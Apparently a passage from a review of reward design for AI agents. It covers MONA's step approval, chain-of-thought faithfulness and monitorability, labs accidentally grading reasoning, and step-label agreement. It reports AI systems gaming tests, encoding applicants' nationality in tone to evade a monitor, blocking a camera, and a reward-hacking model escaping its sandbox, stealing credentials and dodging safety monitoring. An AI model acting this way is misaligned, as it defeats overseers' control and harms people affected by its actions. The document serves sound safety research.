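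### How MONA removes later credit

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea with MONA. The first half of the name, "myopic optimization", means that training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step. The second half, "with non-myopic approval", means that this reward includes a reviewer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

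r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps

With MONA, it learns to maximise

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward through at least two steps that work only together. In one experiment, an agent writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score depends on how many of the tests it passes. The agent can therefore cheat by writing correct tests that almost any program would pass.

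Suppose an agent can write either thorough or easy tests for its program. Both sets score 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes half of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. The total reward is the fraction of tests passed plus a tenth of the correctness score. This gives 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59 with thorough tests and 1.00 + 0.09 = 1.09 with easy ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.09 either way, so the policy gains nothing by making the tests easier.

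Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under MONA, an action can raise the reward that training assigns to it only through its immediate result, including the reviewer's approval, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the action's effects on all later states and rewards. The theorem does not rule out the agent gaining reward by misleading the reviewer about the current step.

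### Results in three environments

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same step rewards. The methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. In the programming task, they trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. It earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

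The second task was to approve or reject loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent rewrote each application without the nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's performance fell sharply.

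The agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances reassuringly and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on it. *MONA three month later* (2025) reports that accidentally reversing the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, gave almost the same result, so the penalty was not what led the agent to hide the information. The paper suggests that earlier safety training may have already made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

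In the third task, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The agent blocked the camera when training gave credit over a long enough horizon, but did the task as intended under MONA. When training started from a policy that already blocked the camera, MONA removed that behavior. This suggests that MONA changes which strategies are rewarded, rather than only keeping the policy from discovering the bad ones.

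Because the step rewards were shared, this is the most direct evidence on whether step signals prevent shortcuts. They did not prevent them when earlier steps were also trained on later rewards. But Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the step rewards, and a judge that also scored test coverage might have stopped that particular shortcut. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so the evidence about longer tasks comes from the grid task.

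### Approval has to be a forecast

A developer might want to automate the reviewer by running the task to its end from each step and using the result as approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, using a frozen model to make the decision after the agent's rewrite. The agent returned to the shortcut of putting the nationality into the tone of its rewrite. The frozen model responded to the tone, and the resulting score counted as approval.

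This result limits the use of rollout labels for credit assignment, because they favor any shortcut that raises the final score, as in the hotel repair. MONA needs a reviewer to judge whether a plan looks good before anyone sees its consequences.

The reviewer's tools can also affect which steps get approved. Farquhar and colleagues consider a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the agent will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the reviewer would then approve the step without learning why it worked. The safest but most restrictive option is for reviewers to judge a step by whether it would help them finish the task themselves. In the paper's main experiments, approval was instead based on a prediction of how useful the step would be if the agent carried on.

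The MONA paper points out that ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA, because people usually rate one reply at a time. MONA extends this to tasks in which an agent also receives rewards from its environment.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can outperform its reviewer, but only to a degree. In the earlier example of rewriting or patching a module, suppose the reviewer would always rewrite and skip testing, which earns 0, and scores each action by what they would earn if they took over after it. Patching then scores ½ and rewriting scores 0, so the agent patches. At the next step, testing scores 2/3 and skipping scores ½, so it tests. The agent earns 2/3, which is more than the reviewer's 0 but less than the 1 it could have earned by rewriting and testing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with this kind of approval the agent always does at least as well as the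 reviewer would, and that with perfect foresight it does as well as possible.

Real reviewers can't perfectly foresee which steps will work. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol (move 37) that top players at first took for a blunder. The move turned out to be brilliant, but a reviewer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it. Go has an exact definition of winning, so the move was a real improvement. When the reward is flawed, an equally surprising move could be a discovery or a shortcut, and the reviewer may be unable to tell which.

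*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, reports figures for the grid task from the original team's released data on a neural-network policy. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. These results confirm what the released data contain but do not come from an independent training run.

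Heath then replaced the perfect reviewer with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, the other the probability that it was cheating, and the reward was the first minus the second. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from this pilot whether imperfect approval prevents cheating. The pilot does illustrate how much MONA depends on the reviewer, who has to supply nearly all the guidance towards finishing the task.

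In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. A team member explained in the discussion of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a post introducing the method, that little serious reward hacking was happening. By the summer of 2026, that was no longer a safe assumption.

### Shortcuts in larger models

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. The model learned to cheat in those environments and also behaved worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key.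 Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

The model's written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. When a test had no obvious grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign of sabotage or of attempts to protect itself. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training plausibly contributed to the real security incidents that several laboratories disclosed in 2026.

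The before-and-after comparison shows that this training changed the model, but not how much of the change came from the loopholes rather than from a large amount of reinforcement learning. Measuring that would require the same amount of training on environments without loopholes. The experiment also doesn't estimate how often shortcuts arise in ordinary training, because the researchers chose environments they knew to be hackable.

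*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a training run that was not designed to produce cheating. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The second set reverses the two preferences. They then compared how often each copy used the style:

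grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the other authority prefers it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader against the other authority. The researchers applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

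To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model showed a much smaller change.

These results concern graders in general, including people or models that score steps, so step signals might produce the same tendency. The experiment did not compare step signals with outcome signals. MONA's theorem does not rule out this tendency with step signals, because the agent still has an incentive to please whoever approves the current step.

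### How common are shortcuts?

Published figures for recent models measure different things. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness of a grader isn't cheating, but the card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracks whether its environment is exploitable and that this can affect its behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that cheating on tasks increased more during post-training than any other type of misaligned behaviour. Post-training combines many signals, so the increase can't be attributed to outcome rewards alone.

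Researchers can count shortcuts directly if they build tasks around a known loophole. ImpossibleBench uses coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. *Steering RL training* describes how models given such tasks altered or deleted the tests they had to pass. It also sets up a training environment with a related loophole, where the policy can replace the function that grades it but isn't told that it can.

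Smaller models have sometimes failed to find such loopholes. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on hackable coding tasks. Across many variations, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In early versions of the MONA team's programming task, the model also rarely tried to cheat, and both training methods produced acceptable policies.

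Training can reinforce only what a policy sometimes does, which probably explains most of the difference between these results and those for larger models. If so, shortcuts will become more common as models get better at finding them, and the absence of shortcuts in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one won't use them.

Qi and colleagues trained a model that repeatedly tried to get around deployment safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Rewarding an agent only for its results could produce this behaviour, but the experiment does not show whether step-level signals would have prevented it.

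### Three remedies

Developers can improve the outcome check, penalise forbidden steps, or reward steps for being approved, with no credit for the outcome. The table compares these remedies on four shortcuts. Some entries are experimental results, and the others follow from how the methods work.

| Shortcut | Better outcome check | Penalty on forbidden steps | Step approval without outcome credit |
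|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a test, as in the hotel repair | Works if the agent can't edit the final tests | Works, because a program can detect the edit | Works if the reviewer rejects the edit |
| Writing correct but easy tests | Works if trainers have good tests of their own | Hard, because no single action is forbidden | Worked in the MONA experiment |
| Hiding nationality in the tone of a summary | Needs outcome data without the bias | Failed, because the monitor looked for mentions | Worked in the MONA experiment |
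| Writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers | Works if the final tests use new cases | Works only if a program can detect it | Fails unless the reviewer notices, because one step is enough |

A better outcome check is the simplest remedy, and it leaves the agent free to find unexpected solutions. But Uesato and colleagues point out that trainers can correct only the tampering they detect, so they may fix the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. Qi and colleagues say reward hacking is very hard to eliminate in large training runs. They recommend searching environments for loopholes before training and monitoring transcripts during it. They also suggest inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the shortcut so that taking it doesn't teach the model to break rules in general.

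Even a perfect check might not fully stop models from aiming to appear successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes this behavior, and its author is unsure how much of it would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training environments.

Penalties on forbidden steps work best where a program can recognise the action. Li and Shi list editing test files as an action that can trigger a penalty, which would cover step 5 of the hotel repair. But a penalty covers only what someone thought to forbid, and if outcome credit stays in place, the agent is still rewarded for any version of the shortcut that the rule misses. The loan agent's score rose this way while its monitor flagged almost nothing.

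Of the three, only step approval without outcome credit can remove the incentive for a shortcut nobody has noticed, and only if the shortcut takes more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for the reviewer to evaluate accurately, and using other methods to help the reviewer detect shortcuts within a step.

Developers can combine better checks and penalties with ordinary outcome training, but step approval no longer protects against shortcuts if they restore full outcome credit. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which each step gets credit only for rewards over the next few steps. On the grid, a longer window generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. The best window length depends on how many steps a shortcut needs, which a developer usually won't know in advance.

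## Whether written reasoning produces the answer, and what happens when it is scored

A reviewer learns something about a model by approving its written reasoning only if the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer. Often it doesn't. Some models settle on an answer early, or before they write anything, and the rest of the text has little effect. Rewarding that text changes what the model writes but may not change how it solves the problem. When the reasoning does affect the answer, a model whose reasoning is scored may learn to write what the scorer likes, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone who reads it for signs of misconduct.

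### Two tests of a chain of thought

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of written reasoning, which they call causal importance and sufficiency.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens and make the model answer at once. They record p_k, the probability the model then gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning, and compare it with p_T, the probability after all T tokens. The score is the average difference over all the cuts:

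CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution covers two outcomes, giving that answer or not giving it. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 if the answer is equally likely under both distributions, and 1 if it is certain under one and impossible under the other.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and ends by giving its answer a probability of 0.95. If that probability is 0.05 for the first 80 tokens and 0.95 from then on, the score is 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57. If it is 0.95 from the first token, the score is 0. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.95 after ten tokens, the score is only 0.07, although those ten tokens produced the entire increase. A score just above zero can therefore mean either that the reasoning had little effect on the answer or that a short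 opening passage determined the answer.

Sufficiency is whether the written reasoning gives a reader enough to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete any literal statement of the answer from the reasoning, then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. Reasoning can pass this test with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Scores from another verifier model correlated with these at 0.97, so the choice of verifier made little difference.

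Reasoning can be sufficient without being causally important, as when a model settles on its answer and then writes a neat derivation of it. The reverse is also possible, since a model may rely on notes that are too cryptic to be sufficient.

### What outcome training did on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. The tasks included geometry, small Sudokus and matrix manipulation. They used GRPO with 20,000 examples per task and rewarded only the final answer.

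Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Outcome training thus neither generally worsened reasoning nor reliably improved it. Tasks on which the untrained model's reasoning scored low seldom improved much.

The likely reason is that the model could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning in writing. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained more models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than those that wrote reasoning. On the other tasks, the models that wrote reasoning were ahead by about 18 points. This also supports the two measures, since the models did not need written reasoning on the tasks where it scored as unused.

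In an extreme case, the prompt for a Llama model of similar size used the placeholder "reasoning process here" to show where the reasoning should go. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the model wrote only those three words as its reasoning, so a step judge would have had nothing to assess.

Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The threshold isn't sharp, though. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A plausible explanation is that outcome rewards favour reasoning that produces the answer when a model can't learn the task without it. That would be encouraging for training agents, since few models could repair a large program without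 written reasoning. But these experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and allowed about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, so they provide little direct evidence about long tasks.

### Two ways to make the reasoning count

As a first remedy, Yu and colleagues added a little imitation training before the outcome training. For eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model to reproduce this reasoning, without the final answers, and then applied the usual outcome training.

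| Worked solutions imitated first | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without imitation and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger imitation sets. In the 2022 comparison on grade-school mathematics, imitating human solutions also improved the written steps but hardly changed the answers. The results may differ because the small model learned a new method from o3-mini's solutions. If so, some of the gain in accuracy came from that method rather than from greater reliance on written reasoning.

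The other remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the two scores to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome + α × sufficiency, or reward = outcome + β × causal importance

Weights of 1 worked best. To save computation, Yu and colleagues measured causal importance at ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token. Each reward generally raised both scores, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome training alone. Three further runs with the causal-importance reward confirmed that it did not reduce accuracy, although ordinary outcome training improved faster at first. The sufficiency reward took too much computation to test repeatedly. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks that the model could hardly do at all, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve those tasks.

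A model could cheat on the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the verifier no longer needs the question separately. Yu and colleagues therefore removed paraphrases of the question and measured sufficiency again, and it still improved.

These signals give each attempt one score for its reasoning as a whole. They don't show which line was useful, so they aren't step signals in the usual sense.

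### Removing one step at a time

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deletes one step at a time from four models' solutions to MATH-500 problems and asks a judge model for the answer. At every level of difficulty, more than 90% of the steps could be deleted without changing the judge's answer. The few indispensable steps were scattered across problems of intermediate difficulty, not concentrated in the hardest ones.

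Order seems to matter just as little. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a finished chain of thought lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in all three subject areas tested. Shuffling the words left models with 62% to 89% of their accuracy on a mathematics competition, but shuffling the tokens reduced it almost to zero. Models not trained to reason were nearly as robust to shuffled lines and words, so the robustness doesn't come from reinforcement learning.

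These results show only what a model needs to extract an answer from a finished text, which is less than it needed to produce that text. If the hotel agent's later notes repeat its leap-year finding, a reader can reach the right diagnosis without the original line, but the agent could not have written those notes without making the discovery. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise attributes inconclusive results from its single-step experiments to redundancy, because a model can recover the answer from other steps even after losing an important one.

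*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) classes a model's reasoning as "decorative" if removing steps rarely changes the answer. It considers the objection that such reasoning may instead be redundant. If a model follows k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step disrupts at most one of them. The paper infers that at most 1/k of the steps can be necessary, and argues that redundancy can't explain the results of the models it classes as decorative. The bound seems too weak to support that conclusion. With only two complete routes, deleting any single step leaves the other route intact, so no step is necessary even though the model may have used both.

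A better test is to measure the answer's probability at the end of each reasoning step, as *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did. In several model families, the models switched abruptly from tentative guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The steps after this "commitment boundary" did not change the answer's probability. Stopping at the boundary shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance.

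This is stronger evidence that late steps have little influence, because it concerns the model's own answer as it forms. But a step that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful. A model that checks its work and finds no error will keep the same answer, but the check might have corrected a wrong one. The small loss from stopping early suggests that such corrections were rare on the tasks tested.

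Step labels should therefore be most useful before the commitment boundary. After it, a label mostly teaches the model how to write up or check a decision it has already made. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a method for finding the steps that matter by hiding sentences one at a time to find the one whose absence makes the answer least predictable to the model. The method then finds the sentence that most affects that one, and continues backwards to the source material, producing a chain of sentences on which the answer depends. The attention method for training agents traced a similar chain, but it recorded only which steps a model drew on, whereas hiding a sentence tests its effect. Redundancy is still a problem, because hiding one of two equivalent sentences may change very little.

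Evidence about the largest models is thinner and comes mostly from their developers. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not drop, so on those problems the model was not relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. The model could also handle much longer mathematical tasks with written reasoning than without it. But it still gained a little when filler such as "1 2 3" took the place of reasoning, so it can do some useful computation while writing unrelated text.

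### Causes that never reach the page

Deletion tests can't detect an influence that the reasoning never mentions, because there is nothing to delete. To find such omissions, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, found that models often used hints without mentioning them. Anthropic cites the study in the risk report to help argue that no frontier model can be trusted to give a complete account of how it reasons. For Mythos Preview, it claims only that if a topic is missing from the written reasoning, the model probably did no long, sequential reasoning about it, because such reasoning needs the text to carry results from one stage to the next. A short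 thought, such as noticing a hint, can occur without being written down.

A step labeller can miss what a solution leaves out. Every line may be true, relevant and even necessary, so the labeller would approve every step, even though the reason for choosing that solution is missing.

Still, incomplete reasoning can be very informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations of three kinds:

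- Researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- Experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
- The monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could see the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor. Monitoring worked less well on some tests, including one of whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and changed little afterwards. These are only two runs, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline with more training.

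OpenAI's explanation for these results depends on the reasoning not being scored. Outcome training reinforces whatever reasoning helps produce a good answer and does not penalise its content, so a model that plans to cheat gains nothing directly by leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model's reasoning to meet specific criteria can cause the model to hide its intent, and advised against applying strong pressure of this kind (quoted by thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*). Two developers have since found that they had applied some of this pressure by mistake.

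In May 2026, OpenAI reported that automated graders had been able to read the reasoning of several released models during parts of their reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the error with a new system for detecting such exposure and, after investigating, concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It had shared a draft with outside researchers, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT means chain of thought) mostly agrees with the conclusion.

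OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories.

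According to Redwood Research, this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise justify. The remaining doubt is about effects too small for these measurements to detect. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't read it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If small changes in instructions alter 3% of scores, this comparison would not detect an effect of reasoning on 1% of them.

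Such an effect could matter if it fell mainly on rare, important passages. If the model's reasoning mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be about 15 trajectories per million for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The average monitorability score might not change, but the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated a chance of around 3% that the accident had suppressed this kind of evidence.

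To estimate how large the danger could be, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately applied pressure to reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the experiments did not produce large changes in the properties measured. But those properties included how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might learn to omit rare admissions much sooner than it learns to sound confident. The reviewer would like to see the experiments repeated to account for this.

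Anthropic's exposure was larger. Its risk report on Mythos Preview states that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and that this code sometimes included preference models. The error affected only episodes that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the time, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

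Anthropic later found more sources of exposure. Its August 2026 report, as quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that training used exposed reasoning in the following shares of episodes:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

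These are lower bounds, and the figure for Mythos Preview may differ from the earlier 8% because it includes only episodes used in training. According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in a test that gives a model a secret side task. Anthropic found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful in other ways.

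The two companies' conclusions don't necessarily conflict. The error affected a larger share of Mythos Preview's training than of GPT-5.4 Thinking's, and the companies used different rewards and tests. Repeating the whole training without the error would give the best evidence, and OpenAI's repeat of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to that.

Some of these accidents should have been easy to catch. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, a sample of that size would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. The sample would usually miss an earlier error in Opus 4.6's training, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rare errors, the post proposes changing only the reasoning in many recorded trajectories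 and checking whether the reward changes.

### Should anyone score the reasoning?

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues thought it safer to reward reasoning that people endorse. In 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a rule against much the same practice. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that if training rewards only the results of reasoning, it doesn't directly reward a model for hiding misaligned aims in that reasoning, so people can use the reasoning to see what the model has learned.

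Part of the disagreement arises because the text now has a different purpose. Lightman's labellers marked solutions that were the model's output, and a student or engineer who receives a solution wants every step to be right. A current reasoning model usually writes private reasoning before a separate answer, and that reasoning is also evidence about the model. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good may make it a better explanation but weaker evidence, because a reader can no longer tell whether clean reasoning reflects good conduct or training to write that way.

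Lightman's argument also assumes that endorsed reasoning leads to endorsed behaviour. Yu and colleagues' results show that this link can be weak. If a model decides before it writes its reasoning, rewarding better text may not change the decision.

One obvious compromise is to score an agent's actions and outputs but not its private reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried to follow this rule, and that it hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning.

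Such a rule still leaves plenty of an agent's behaviour to score. A judge can see the edited test in the hotel repair without reading any reasoning, and so can a program that penalises edits to test files. Step labels from rollouts also comply with the rule, even when they apply to lines of reasoning, because they depend on whether the task later succeeds and not on anyone's opinion of the text. A process reward model that grades each line of private reasoning would break the rule. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language also broke it, though mildly.

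The rule makes steps harder to judge. OpenAI found that monitors do much worse without the reasoning, and a judge that scores steps probably would too. At step 2 of the hotel repair, a judge restricted to actions can tell that the agent rewrote some rounding code and two more tests failed, but not whether the agent had a sensible hypothesis or was guessing. A developer can still let a separate monitor read the reasoning, as long as its verdicts don't feed back into the reward.

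It is also getting harder to say where private reasoning ends. Pachocki explains that current models mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Training on visible text can also affect private text. In an appendix to Redwood Research's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this spillover has done more than the accidents to reduce how much of their reasoning Anthropic's models write down, because the models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and output.

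The policy has not been enough to preserve monitorability at OpenAI either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable. Besides the mixing of reasoning with supervised text, Pachocki attributes the general decline to models getting better at controlling their own reasoning and being able to do more without writing anything down.

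The experiments on 40 puzzles show a different problem with the rule against scoring reasoning. The reasoning was not scored, and on nearly half the tasks it became less important to the answer. Reasoning that a model doesn't use is poor evidence of how it reached its decision. When Yu and colleagues broke the rule and rewarded causal importance or sufficiency, both properties improved.

Their two rewards carry different risks. The causal-importance reward is computed from the model's own answer probabilities, without anyone judging the text. A policy could inflate this reward by delaying its decision until late in the text, but not by sounding honest. The sufficiency reward comes from a model that reads the reasoning, so it is closer to the pressure that OpenAI advises against. It favours text that leads clearly to the answer, whatever actually caused the answer. In a hint experiment, a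 tidy derivation of the hinted answer could get full marks without mentioning the hint.

So a ban on all rewards for reasoning seems too broad, at least for small models on puzzles. But Yu and colleagues did not test whether the models left things out of their written reasoning, and the puzzles offered no incentive to conceal anything. Researchers could test whether the causal-importance reward is safe by using it to train a larger model on tasks where it could cheat, and running OpenAI's monitorability tests before and after training.

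Training a model to imitate a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning fits the rule better, because nobody scores the reasoning the model later produces on its own. But this method depends on the quality of the examples. Redwood Research notes in its review of OpenAI's accident that companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, and a new model may then inherit reasoning that is already hard to monitor.

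## How accurately people and models can judge single steps

The best automatic judge that Fan and colleagues tested on their agent trajectories labels 82% of steps correctly but finds the first error in only 66% of trajectories. When a new group of people labelled some of the same trajectories without help, they matched the recorded labels on only 84% of steps. Step-level training labels therefore contain many mistakes, and judges tend to err by approving steps they should reject.

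### How far people agree

Even in grade-school mathematics, people often disagree about whether a solution contains a bad step. In the 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, the best version that only selected among solutions had a trace error rate of 0.5% if both raters had to find an error and 6.5% if one was enough. In a sample of 200 solutions, that means both raters faulted 1 solution and a single rater faulted 12 others. When one rater faulted a solution from the weaker outcome-only model, the other was more likely to agree, perhaps because its errors were more obvious. Uesato and colleagues also removed about 20% of their annotation data. Lightman and colleagues required 75% agreement when screening labellers for PRM800K, their set of about 800,000 step labels.

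On agent trajectories, two annotators labelled each attempt in Fan and colleagues' set and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Some of that is luck, because most steps are correct and two people guessing in the right proportions would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.767, which implies chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators got about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

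Fan and colleagues also gave the annotators official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, because pilot studies had shown that complex agent tasks were ambiguous and tiring to label. The final labels matched each model's on only 67% to 72% of steps, so people didn't simply copy them. To check for subtler influence, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions, which produced the 84% figure. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the task easier. That is plausible, but the suggestions may also have biased both original annotators in the same direction. Either way, the best automatic judge comes close to what unaided people achieve on these labels.

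People still seem to disagree when they judge whole attempts. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people judged whether each of 1,019 computer-use attempts had succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled the split decisions. A set of 284 hard cases came mostly from these splits, so the three people must have disagreed on at least one attempt in seven. In another study, two people chose the better of two attempts, and their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.71 for complex plans to 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests.

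Models can also help people find errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critique.

### What automatic judges miss

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges of single steps. The best was a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, though newer models may do better. The table shows its results on the four sets of tasks. The last column shows the share of steps a judge would get right by approving every step, estimated from the mix of labels in each set.

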